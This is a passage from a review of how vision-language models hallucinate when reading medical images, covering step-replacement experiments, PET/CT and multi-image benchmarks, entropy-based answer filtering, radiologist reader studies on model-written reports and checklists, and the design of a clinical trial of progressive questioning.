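In about four cases out of ten, at least one step is wrong, even though each step looks fairly reliable on its own. The diagnosis can still be right in some of those cases, because the model still has the image and may recover. If it has a 50% chance of answering correctly after a wrong step, the last answer will be correct about 84% of the time. That is lower than 90%, and the written record will sometimes contain a false step followed by a correct diagnosis.

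Checking each answer before the next question can help, but the check has to leave correct answers alone. If each step is correct with probability r, and the check corrects a share c of wrong answers but overturns a share f of correct ones, the reliability of a step becomes

r × (1 − f) + (1 − r) × c

The table shows the effect when r is 90% and the check corrects half of the wrong answers.

| Check after each answer | Each step correct | All five correct |
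|---|---|---|
| No check | 90% | 59% |
| Overturns no correct answers | 95% | 77% |
| Overturns 5% of correct answers | 90.5% | 61% |
| Overturns 10% of correct answers | 86% | 47% |

In this example, correct answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the check does more harm than good once it overturns more than about 5.6% of correct answers. A radiologist could probably stay below that rate on questions as simple as whether the tops of both lungs are in view, but a model that checks its own answers may not. Checking helps most at the early steps, because a mistake there can affect every later answer.

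### Questions the model doesn't choose

Chain-of-thought experiments test only part of the case for progressive questioning, because the model still decides what to describe. In M3CoTBench, for example, the model ignored a blood cell's granules, which an outside questioner could have asked about directly.

Asking separate questions also lets a person or program correct or delete a false statement before the model continues, or ask again with an enlarged image. In a chain of thought, the false statement stays in the reply and influences everything that follows. None of the image experiments described here, including DrVD-Bench's multi-turn test, allowed such corrections.

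These differences may partly explain why methods such as AMANDA reported gains while plain chain of thought reduced accuracy, although AMANDA also used a stronger language model. Neither approach helps if the model can't interpret the faint line at the edge of the lung.

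## Experiments that locate the step where the error begins

When a model misses the small pneumothorax, the error can begin at any of three steps. The model may not detect the thin line above the right lung. It may describe the line correctly but fail to recall that a line with no lung markings beyond it suggests air outside the lung. Or it may state both facts and still conclude that the X-ray is normal. All three count as the same mistake in an accuracy score, but each calls for a different follow-up question.

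To find the faulty step, experts or another model can mark each step of a written explanation as right or wrong. A more direct way is to replace one step with a correct version and let the model continue from there. If the answer changes from wrong to right, the replaced step was probably at fault.

### Replacing one part of an answer

In *ClinHallu*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a replacement experiment with 11 models on 7,031 questions from VQA-RAD, PathVQA, MedFrameQA (whose questions involve several images) and MedXpertQA (expert-level questions that often include a patient's history). Each model wrote its answer in three parts: a description of the image, the relevant medical knowledge, and a conclusion drawn from both. For one brain scan, the description is that fluid looks bright, the knowledge is that fluid is bright on T2-weighted MRI scans and dark on T1-weighted ones, and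 the conclusion is that the scan is T2-weighted.

Every question also has a reference version of the three parts. The researchers compared four conditions, and the model had the image in all of them.

| Condition | Description | Knowledge | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | Model's own | Model's own | Model's own |
| Correct description | Reference | Written anew by the model | Written anew by the model |
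| Correct knowledge | Model's own | Reference | Written anew by the model |
| Both correct | Reference | Reference | Written anew by the model |

In one MedXpertQA question, a teenage boy has injured his hip at a track competition, and the model has to name the muscle responsible. The X-ray shows a small bone fragment separated from the front of the pelvis, where the rectus femoris, a thigh muscle, attaches. Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead described a fracture near the top of the thigh bone and chose the gluteus medius, a hip muscle. Given a correct list of which muscles attach where, it kept its incorrect description and chose the same wrong muscle. Given a correct description of the X-ray as well, it chose the rectus femoris. The published example leaves out the run with only the description corrected, so it doesn't show whether the model needed the list.

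The table gives averages over the 11 models, with gains in percentage points.

| Test | Original accuracy | Gain from correct description | Gain from correct knowledge | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 71.9% | 15.5 | 4.6 | 20.0 |
| PathVQA | 65.2% | 12.7 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| MedFrameQA | 61.0% | 13.2 | 15.7 | 24.7 |
| MedXpertQA | 42.6% | 13.8 | 33.4 | 43.4 |

A correct image description raised scores by about the same amount on all four tests. The gain from correct knowledge varied much more, from under 5 points on VQA-RAD, where most questions are simple, to 33 on MedXpertQA. It also depended on the model. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the 11, gained only 7.5 points from correct knowledge on MedXpertQA and 1.5 on VQA-RAD, but 8.3 and 12.5 from a correct description. For a model that already has most of the medical knowledge it needs, reading the image is the larger remaining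 problem.

The researchers also counted how often each part contained a hallucination. To avoid counting earlier mistakes twice, they assessed the knowledge after supplying a correct description, and the conclusion after supplying a correct description and correct knowledge. On average, about 50% of descriptions, 25% of knowledge statements and 10% of conclusions contained a hallucination. MedGemma had the highest rate for conclusions, at 30.5%, partly because it often failed to finish its answer after the researchers replaced the earlier parts.

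On VQA-RAD, 42.9% of descriptions contained a hallucination but only 28.1% of answers were wrong, so at least 14.8% of all answers were correct despite a faulty description. A user who checks only the final answer would miss these hallucinations, and a multi-turn system would carry them into its next question.

### Answers fixed and answers broken

Because an average gain can hide answers that got worse, Yang and colleagues report both a fix rate, the share of wrong answers that a replacement corrected, and a break rate, the share of right answers that it made wrong.

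On MedXpertQA, giving models a correct description corrected 42% of their wrong answers but made 22% of their right answers wrong. Giving them correct knowledge corrected 64% and made 10% wrong. At those rates, a model that first gets 43 of 100 questions right would get roughly 57 right with the description and 75 with the knowledge.

| Replacement | Wrong answers fixed (of 57) | Right answers broken (of 43) | Right answers afterwards |
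|---|---|---|---|
| Correct description | 24 | 9 | 58 |
| Correct knowledge | 36 | 4 | 75 |

On VQA-RAD the order reverses, and a correct description fixed 73% of wrong answers while correct knowledge fixed 29%.

Correct descriptions sometimes led a model to change a right answer to a wrong one, probably in part because some of the original answers were lucky guesses. The models also wrote at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have changed on a second attempt even without the replacement, and the experiment has no control run to measure how many. These random changes raise both rates but shouldn't affect the average gain much.

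### Who wrote the reference steps

Qwen3.5-Plus wrote the reference steps, and a related model, Qwen3.5-27B, filtered them and then judged the answers. Seven of the 11 models tested were also from the Qwen family. Gemini 3 Flash still came first despite any bias towards Qwen models, but such a bias could have affected closer comparisons.

Two evaluators with medical backgrounds from the researchers' own group checked the judge on a tenth of the benchmark. They agreed with it on 94.0% of answers, 91.7% of descriptions, 89.7% of knowledge statements and 90.3% of conclusions. The evaluators agreed with each other only slightly more often (91.0% to 96.2%), so the judge seems reliable enough for averages.

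That check doesn't cover the reference steps. The filter kept a reference if it had the right format and supported the correct answer, so a description with a false detail could still pass. It also removed questions that Qwen3.5-Plus got wrong, probably including some about the hardest images.

A more serious problem is that Qwen3.5-Plus had the question when it wrote each description. It was instructed not to refer to the question, but the question could still affect which details it mentioned. In the hip case, the reference description gives the exact position of the bone fragment, and a reader who knows anatomy could name the muscle without the X-ray. The replacement therefore supplies accurate observations and also selects the relevant ones. Yang and colleagues didn't test the descriptions without the images, and neither did Wu and colleagues in their experiment on supplied descriptions.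 The low error rate for conclusions has a similar weakness, since little reasoning remains once a model has both the decisive finding and the relevant rule.

### Training on each part

The same researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on different parts of the reference steps, using 1,221 questions from VQA-RAD and 10,187 from PathVQA. In the table, "visual hallucination" is the share of image descriptions that contained a hallucination.

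| Training material | VQA-RAD accuracy | VQA-RAD visual hallucination | PathVQA accuracy | PathVQA visual hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 80.4% | 32.3% | 72.7% | 34.7% |
| Answer only | 82.8% | 28.2% | 73.6% | 32.8% |
| Description | 82.2% | 22.8% | 77.1% | 30.2% |
| Knowledge | 81.9% | 31.5% | 75.6% | 44.8% |
| Description and knowledge | 82.5% | 27.0% | 77.9% | 28.0% |
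| All three parts | 83.7% | 22.6% | 78.8% | 27.6% |

This experiment is the closest available test of whether models do worse because their training data omit the observations behind a conclusion. Unlike the classifiers in Step-CoT, this model writes its own answers. On VQA-RAD, training on descriptions alone reduced visual hallucination almost as much as training on all three parts. Training on knowledge alone made descriptions of PathVQA images much worse.

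The gains in accuracy were less consistent. Full training beat answer-only training by 5.2 points on PathVQA but by only 0.9 points on VQA-RAD. The published percentages fit a VQA-RAD test set of about 337 questions, so a 0.9-point lead is about three questions.

Some of the fall in hallucination may also reflect a change in style, because the judge compared each description with one written by Qwen3.5-Plus, and the training taught the model to write like Qwen3.5-Plus. Training on a stronger model's descriptions also passes on some of that model's skill, so the result doesn't isolate the value of writing observations down. The experiment always kept the three parts in the same order, so it can't show whether order matters.

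### Four steps on PET/CT scans

VQA-RAD and PathVQA use single flat images. *Med-StepBench* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,500 whole-body cancer scans from a hospital in Vietnam. Each scan combines CT, which shows anatomy, with PET, which shows where the body takes up an injected tracer. Models received either the full volume or flat views from three directions.

The benchmark gives the model a scan and a statement about it, and the model classifies the statement as matching the image or not. Some statements come from clinicians' reports, and others contain a deliberate error.

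| Step | Task | Example of a deliberate error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anatomy | Identify the body region and organs | Kidneys in a view of the head and neck |
| 2. Lesion | Decide whether and where there is an abnormality | No abnormality, although the report describes one |
| 3. Features | Describe the lesion's size, position and tracer uptake | A very different size |
| 4. Diagnosis | Name the disease | A disease that the scan doesn't support |

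The benchmark has just over a million image-statement pairs, but 97% of them belong to the anatomy step. The next table gives F1 scores for detecting the false statements, in English and without extra information.

| Model | Type | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General, flat images | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General, flat images | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
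| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General, flat images | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General, flat images | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-Med | Medical, flat images | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Med-Flamingo | Medical, flat images | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| MedM-VL 2D | Medical, flat images | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| MedM-VL 3D | Medical, full volume | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
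| M3D | Medical, full volume | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

The two full-volume models and MedM-VL 2D did worst on lesion features. Gemini 2.5 Flash, LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo did worst on diagnosis. The strongest general models were nearly perfect on anatomy and much weaker on everything else, and their scores varied little across the last three steps.

These scores make the models look better than they are. Half the statements at steps three and four are false, so a program that called every statement false would have an F1 of 0.67. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat that at both steps. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026.

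Nguyen and colleagues also gave some models the correct statement from the previous step, which is the best case for multi-turn questioning because no earlier error can carry over. Qwen3-VL-4B improved from 0.63 to 0.72 on diagnosis, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.67 to 0.54 on features and from 0.72 to 0.58 on lesions. The gains in ClinHallu were much larger, probably because its reference text was more informative. The description of the hip X-ray nearly gave the answer, whereas knowing that a scan shows the liver is little help in judging the size of a lesion in it.

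Changing the image sometimes helped more. Qwen3-VL-4B's score on features rose from 0.20 to 0.62 when it received the PET and CT images fused into one picture, as clinicians usually view them, instead of two separate pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 0.62 to 0.67 on the same step, while Med-Flamingo got slightly worse.

In another test, Nguyen and colleagues attached a plausible explanation to the statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 88% of false statements without an explanation but only 70% of those with one written by clinicians. The researchers conclude that persuasive text can override the image. However, if half of the statements in this test were false, the published precision implies that Gemini also rejected 88% of true statements without an explanation and about 76% with one. In that case, it hardly distinguished true statements from false ones in either condition, and the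 explanations mainly made it more likely to accept both.

### Cases with several images

Diagnoses often depend on more than one image. *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedThinkVQA, a benchmark built from 8,067 published teaching cases with an average of 6.6 images each. A model has to describe each image, summarise the findings across the case and choose one of five diagnoses. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose correctly in 57.2% of the 720 test cases. Two clinicians scored 77.1% on a sample of 96.

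For each of 200 cases, the researchers gave four models an image summary written by the experts who had published the case. GPT-5's accuracy rose by 42 points, to about 88%, and the other three models gained between 41.5 and 50.5 points. When the models worked from descriptions or summaries they had written themselves, accuracy fell by 3 to 12.5 points.

The experts knew the diagnosis when they wrote their summaries, which can come close to stating it. In one case the correct answer is a tear where the kidney joins the ureter, and the summary describes urine leaking from a breach at that point. The researchers removed cases whose patient history gave away the diagnosis, but they didn't filter the summaries the same way. The gain from the expert summaries is therefore an upper limit on what better image reading could achieve. The loss from summaries the model writes itself doesn't have this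 problem, and it counts against any method that only tells a model to describe the image before answering.

Yao and colleagues also split GPT-5's explanations into 6,425 steps and had GPT-5 judge them. Of the 1,509 steps it judged faulty, 64% involved misreading an image, 39% faulty reasoning and 24% wrong medical knowledge. Some steps had more than one kind of error. Two medical experts checked 202 steps and found 44 errors, 77% of them in reading images.

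Misreadings affected about 10% of the steps in explanations that ended with the right diagnosis, compared with 23% when the diagnosis was wrong. Reasoning errors increased by a larger factor, from 4% to 16%. Many misreadings therefore don't prevent a correct diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis often involves a reasoning error too. But the reasoning error isn't necessarily the original fault, because a model that starts from a false finding may reason badly as a result.

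In one breast case with this pattern, the patient had abscesses behind both nipples, which appeared on MRI as pockets of fluid surrounded by inflamed tissue. GPT-5 described a small solid growth with no inflammation, decided that this was typical of a papilloma, a benign tumour, and ruled out an abscess because the patient had no pain or redness. An expert marked the description as an image error and the decision as a reasoning error. Asking whether the lesion was solid or filled with fluid would have tested the claim on which the rest of the answer depended.

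Extra reasoning was more useful here than in most single-image tests. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 49.6% with no reasoning to 54.9% at its highest setting. GPT-5 gained 4.6 points from reasoning with no images and 8.1 points with 80% of them, which suggests that reasoning helps a capable model combine findings from several pictures. Weaker models didn't benefit in the same way. With reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 31.3% to 29.1%, and the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B fell from 31.4% to 21.0%.

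### Easy pictures and extra reasoning

Perception is still the main source of error for much newer models, at least on everyday images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception, although only 58% of the questions included an image. The most common faults were misjudging a position or direction (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second AI judge from another company attributed 72% of wrong answers to visual perception.

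To measure reliability, the researchers wrote four versions of each question and counted how often a model answered every version correctly on all four tries. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and rule-following tasks rose from 55.1% at low reasoning effort to 97.5% at high effort, but its score on vision tasks rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Averaged over the 18 models, more reasoning added 28.5 points on tasks with strict written constraints and 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures. More reasoning lowered Gemini 4 Hydrogen's vision score from 62.1% to 47.9%.

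Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had failed, and many of the pictures were AI-generated, so the results can't give an error rate for X-rays. But they make it unlikely that the weak effect of reasoning on medical images is just a problem with older or smaller models. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses on pictures that people find easy, based on 2,876 questions on tasks such as reading text and following moving objects.

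### Choosing the next question

Outside an experiment, reference steps are not available to replace the model's own, but the type of question still suggests what is likely to go wrong. If an accurate description of the image would answer the question, as with the edge of the lung, the next step should be to have the model examine the image again. This should include new visual input where possible, such as an enlarged crop or a fused scan, because a model's own description of the same picture can make its answer worse. It also seems wise to leave the model's earlier explanation out of the prompt, since a plausible explanation can make a model more likely to agree.

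Medical knowledge is more useful when the finding is clear but its meaning isn't, though the content also matters. In the hip case, the reference text listed the attachments of all the candidate muscles, so it helped to choose between them. But when Guo and Terzopoulos described the signs of only one disease, LLaVA-Med reported that disease in nearly every image. A questioner should therefore supply facts that separate the possible diagnoses, though this will probably help the strongest models less.

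Once the finding and the relevant facts are established, more questions can correct little and can still turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the model gives conflicting descriptions of the lung's edge after repeated looks, more reasoning is unlikely to resolve the conflict, and a radiologist should read the X-ray.

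## Evidence from clinical cases and clinical practice

Most experiments so far ask a model isolated questions. In a clinic, a doctor also has the patient's history and test results, and can check a model's answer before acting on it. Few studies approximate these conditions. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, notes that most research on AI in radiology evaluates algorithms in isolation rather than as radiologists use them at work.

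### Case reports turned into dialogues

In August 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues turned 24 published internal medicine cases into dialogues that disclose the evidence in stages (*A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues*). The model starts with the patient's history, examination findings and routine laboratory results. It then receives the images one at a time, without captions, and describes each. In the last turn, it gets the most telling results, such as pathology or genetic tests, then explains its reasoning and names a diagnosis.

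The researchers tested OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, both small models and old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4.1 split each reply and the matching parts of the original article into single claims, and GPT-5.1 matched the reply's claims to the article's. Precision is the share of the model's claims that match the article, and recall is the share of the article's claims that appear in the reply. The last column shows scores for reference dialogues, which GPT-4.1 wrote from the article's text.

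| Measure | o4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reference dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis, precision | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Final diagnosis, recall | 0.45 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Final diagnosis, F1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Image findings, precision | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Image findings, recall | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Image findings, F1 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.54 | 4.29 | 5.00 |
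| Overall reasoning quality (1 to 5) | 2.75 | 2.50 | 4.79 |

The diagnosis scores are low even though the last turn supplied results that can nearly reveal the diagnosis. This is partly due to strict grading, which didn't count a diagnosis as a match if it left out the cause or the organism responsible.

The low precision figures for image findings, which cover 86 images, aren't fabrication rates, because a case report usually mentions only the features that matter for the diagnosis, so a true remark about a normal structure counts against the model. Even in the reference dialogues, 38% of the image findings had no match in the articles. Recall is easier to interpret, and it shows that both models left out about 60% of what the articles described. Their replies were still well organised, so a reader couldn't have judged their accuracy by how sensible they sounded. No clinicians scored the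 dialogues.

The models never received a whole case in one prompt, so the study has no single-step comparison and can't show whether disclosing the evidence in stages helped or hurt. The models also couldn't choose which evidence they saw next, because Wang and colleagues wanted to test how models interpret evidence separately from how they choose it.

### Withholding answers that vary

A system for clinical use could also decline to answer when the model seems unsure. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* tests this on 706 existing images with questions. For each question, the model grouped its 15 sampled replies by meaning, and the researchers calculated

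entropy = −(p₁ log₁₀ p₁ + p₂ log₁₀ p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of replies in each group. Under the stricter of two rules, the system withholds the answer if the entropy is above 0.3. The table applies that rule to some hypothetical sets of replies about one X-ray.

| The 15 replies | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All "normal" | 0 | Answered |
| 9 "normal", 6 "pneumothorax" | 0.29 | Answered |
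| 8 "normal", 7 "pneumothorax" | just over 0.30 | Withheld |
| 12 "normal", 3 naming different diseases | 0.31 | Withheld |
| 15 different diagnoses | 1.18 | Withheld |

GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on those it still answered. But it answered only 334 and left 372, or 53%, unanswered. The published rates imply that the filter stopped about 262 wrong answers and 110 right ones, and let 79 wrong ones through. GPT-4.1 answered 499 questions, and its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 68.3%. (The abstract gives 63.8%, which doesn't fit the results for the two separate datasets.)

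Much of GPT-4o's gain in accuracy came from filtering out the hardest kinds of question. The filter kept 114 of 125 questions about the type of scan, but only 11 of 125 about what was abnormal. If it had kept the same number of each kind, chosen at random, accuracy would still have risen to about 69%. So roughly 18 of the 24.6 points came from an easier mix of questions, and only about 7 from separating right answers from wrong ones of the same kind.

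On the abnormality questions, which are closest to what a patient would ask, agreement between replies was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. After filtering for agreement, GPT-4o got 4 of its 11 remaining answers right. GPT-4.1 got 3 of 31 right, slightly below its rate before filtering.

The filter measures agreement among a model's answers, so it can't catch an error the model repeats. If a strong language prior leads a model to reply "No acute abnormality" 15 times to an X-ray with a small pneumothorax, the entropy is zero, the best possible score. The researchers acknowledge that these confident hallucinations pass the filter, and they want a radiologist to verify answers when safety depends on them.

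The strict rule is also too lenient for yes/no questions. Their answers have only two possible meanings, so entropy can't exceed 0.301, and the rule withholds an answer only when the replies split eight to seven. A model that gives "no" a probability of 0.7 and "yes" 0.3 would pass the rule about 88% of the time. The researchers say each model and application needs its own threshold, and a yes/no checklist would need a much lower one.

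The method cost about $0.72 per question with GPT-4o, mostly for comparing the replies with one another. At that price, filtering the answers to a 14-item checklist would cost about $10 per X-ray. The researchers call their results a best case because, in one of the two datasets, someone had already picked the most informative slice of each CT or MRI scan.

### Radiologists and model-written reports

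*Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these reader studies, had a panel of radiologists judge chest X-ray reports by Flamingo-CXR, a Google model. The model writes a whole report at once, so the study covers long single-step answers.

For 77.7% of X-rays from ordinary inpatients and outpatients, at least half the panel rated the model's report as good as the clinician's or better. The figure was 56.1% for intensive care patients and highest, at 94%, for X-rays that showed nothing important, where the model had the least to miss.

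In the inpatient and outpatient group, the panel also found errors that could affect care in 47.6% of the model's reports and 38.8% of the clinicians'. Both reports had such errors in 24.8% of cases, only the model's in 22.8%, and only the clinician's in 14.0%. Benchmarks such as HalluCXR take their correct answers from radiologists' original reports. Given the clinicians' error rate, some apparent hallucinations on these benchmarks may be findings the radiologist left out.

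Tanno and colleagues also had clinicians correct the model's drafts. In an earlier version of the study, *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), at least one radiologist rated the corrected draft as good as or better than a report by a clinician alone in 80% of the Indian inpatient cases and 66% of the American intensive care cases. This is a low bar, because if two raters chose at random between "better", "worse" and "equivalent", at least one would give a favourable rating 89% of the time. The ratings also don't show whether the person correcting a draft noticed its omissions, which are harder to spot than false sentences.

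Human evaluation is uncommon in this field. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* surveyed 14 models and found that only four had any human evaluation.

*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* used CT scans to check reports on emergency department X-rays. The X-ray of a 35-year-old man with chest discomfort showed fluid around the left lung and an enlarged heart outline. CT confirmed the fluid and also showed fluid around the heart. MedVersa, one of the models, described the X-ray findings correctly but added a pneumothorax that wasn't there. Several other models missed some or all of the real findings. The median report was 5 words long for radiologists and 275 for MedGemma, so a doctor checking MedGemma's reports would have far more text to compare with the image.

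### Do checklists help radiologists?

Researchers often justify progressive questioning by comparing it with the systematic search that radiologists learn. Checklists have had mixed results for radiologists, and even reliable benefits would be only indirect evidence that progressive questioning helps models.

Much of this research concerns satisfaction of search, in which a radiologist who has found one abnormality overlooks another. The consumer chatbots that Sharma and colleagues tested made a similar error when they reported one fracture and stopped. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that the effect may account for up to a third of some kinds of reading error.

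There are three main explanations for why readers miss a second finding. They may stop searching too early, look mainly for things that resemble the first finding, or have less attention and working memory left for the second. The evidence on early stopping conflicts. Some eye-tracking studies found that radiologists searched just as long after a first finding, while *Satisfaction of search*, a newer experiment with a task modelled on medical image reading, links missed second targets to ending the search early.

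In one eye-tracking study that Adamo and colleagues describe, readers had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Even if a checklist directs a reader's eyes to the edge of the lung, the reader can still fail to recognise a faint line there.

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, tested a checklist with 20 readers and 57 chest X-rays. Each reader saw every X-ray twice, with and without an artificial lung nodule, to test whether the nodule made them worse at finding the real abnormalities, an effect called satisfaction of search (SOS). The effect didn't appear with the checklist. But readers detected the real abnormalities less well than readers in an earlier study who had described their search aloud, with an AUC of 0.68 against 0.75. The researchers advised against the checklist and suggested that it may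 have interfered with each reader's own way of searching.

Readers in that experiment had to turn away from the image to use the list. Ten years later, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues removed that problem with a spoken checklist in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (2016). Twenty radiologists read 64 X-rays, and the added nodule still made them more reluctant to report anything else.

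Reluctance to report a finding is different from failure to detect it. *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, by Berbaum and Krupinski, found that a nodule on the radiograph made readers require stronger evidence before reporting another finding, but didn't change how well they could tell abnormal from normal or how long they looked. Similarly, models can carry information about a pneumothorax but always answer "no", although the cause is probably different.

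Medical students seem to benefit more from checklists than radiologists do. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, randomly assigned 40 medical students to read 18 chest X-rays with or without a checklist. On the 13 X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities, compared with 41.9% for students without it, a difference of about three abnormalities per student. The groups did not clearly differ on the three X-rays with a single abnormality.

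The study provides little information about false alarms. Only two X-rays were normal, and students with the checklist read these correctly in 15 of 40 attempts, compared with 13 of 40 for the other students. On the other X-rays, students earned points for abnormalities they found, and the paper mentions no penalty for invented ones. Scoring without such a penalty favours anything that prompts people to report more.

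A report template can also act as a checklist. *Checklists May Be Safe, But They Don't Teach* (Powell, Silberzweig and colleagues, 2012) reports that missed findings increased after two training hospitals introduced a template for CT scans of the face. At the hospital that required it, the share of scans with a missed finding rose from 15.7% to 27.2%. At the other, where trainees used it for under 3% of reports, the share rose from 16.5% to 20.6%, which could be due to chance. The template may not have caused the whole increase, because this was a before-and-after comparison and even the reports at the first hospital that didn't use the template had a miss rate of 21%.

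Radiology Business' *Standardized reporting templates reduce residents' on-call turnaround times* describes a more favourable result for MRI scans of patients with suspected pressure on the spinal cord or the nerves below it. Templates cut the turnaround time for preliminary readings from 54 minutes to 47, and detection didn't change. *The influence of structured reporting* found that templates raised the completeness of head and neck ultrasound reports from 20.5% to 72.4%. However, readers may have only written down more of what they already saw, without noticing anything new, and the same could happen when a model answers extra questions.

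*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how templates affect a reader's search. Eight trainees and students read 35 chest X-rays while a device tracked their eyes. They wrote free text in the first session, filled in a form in the second, and corrected a form already filled in by an AI classifier in the third. The table shows agreement with six experts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

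| Method | Agreement with experts | Time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.58 | 88 seconds |
| Blank form | 0.60 | 37 seconds |
| Form filled in by AI | 0.71 | 25 seconds |

The blank form saved time without a clear gain in accuracy. The AI's suggestions improved accuracy, but the AI alone scored 0.81, so the readers sometimes overruled it when it was right. All the readers used the three methods in the same order on the same X-rays, so practice may have contributed to the later results.

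The form covered only a few kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart, fluid and lung opacities, and had no entry for pneumothorax. Readers using it tended to pay less attention to the tops of the lungs, where air often collects in an upright patient. Khoobi and colleagues measured accuracy only on the listed findings, so the study couldn't detect any harm from this. A series of questions for a model carries the same risk if its author leaves out the feature that matters. Ending with an open question, such as whether anything else looks abnormal, might reduce that risk, though a model could answer by inventing a finding.

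### What a trial would need

None of the studies described here is a clinical trial of progressive questioning, so they can't show whether it changes doctors' decisions or patients' health. Such a trial would randomly assign new patients' scans to either one broad question or a planned series, using the same model and similar amounts of computation. Doctors would see the answers before deciding, and researchers would then count missed findings and false alarms against an independent reading or a later diagnosis.

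Such a trial would have to be large. To detect an increase in sensitivity from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

abnormal scans. For an increase from 60% to 70%, n is about 353. If one scan in ten showed the finding, each group would need about 3,530 patients. Putting both kinds of question to the model about every scan would take fewer patients, but a doctor who saw both sets of answers couldn't provide a fair test of either.

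A series of answers could help or hinder doctors. It gives them more chances to catch a mistake, such as a false statement about the edge of the lung, but also more to read. A plausible chain of answers might also make a wrong conclusion more convincing.

Patients who upload their own scans to a chatbot have even less protection, because usually no one checks the reply. The studies here didn't follow such patients. Sharma and colleagues submitted the images themselves, and Kim and colleagues surveyed professionals about AI tools in general. Documenting a case of false reassurance would require the image, the full conversation, an independent diagnosis and a record of what the patient did next. Even careful collection would probably miss many cases, since a patient who reads "No acute abnormality" and stays home may never learn that the reply was wrong.
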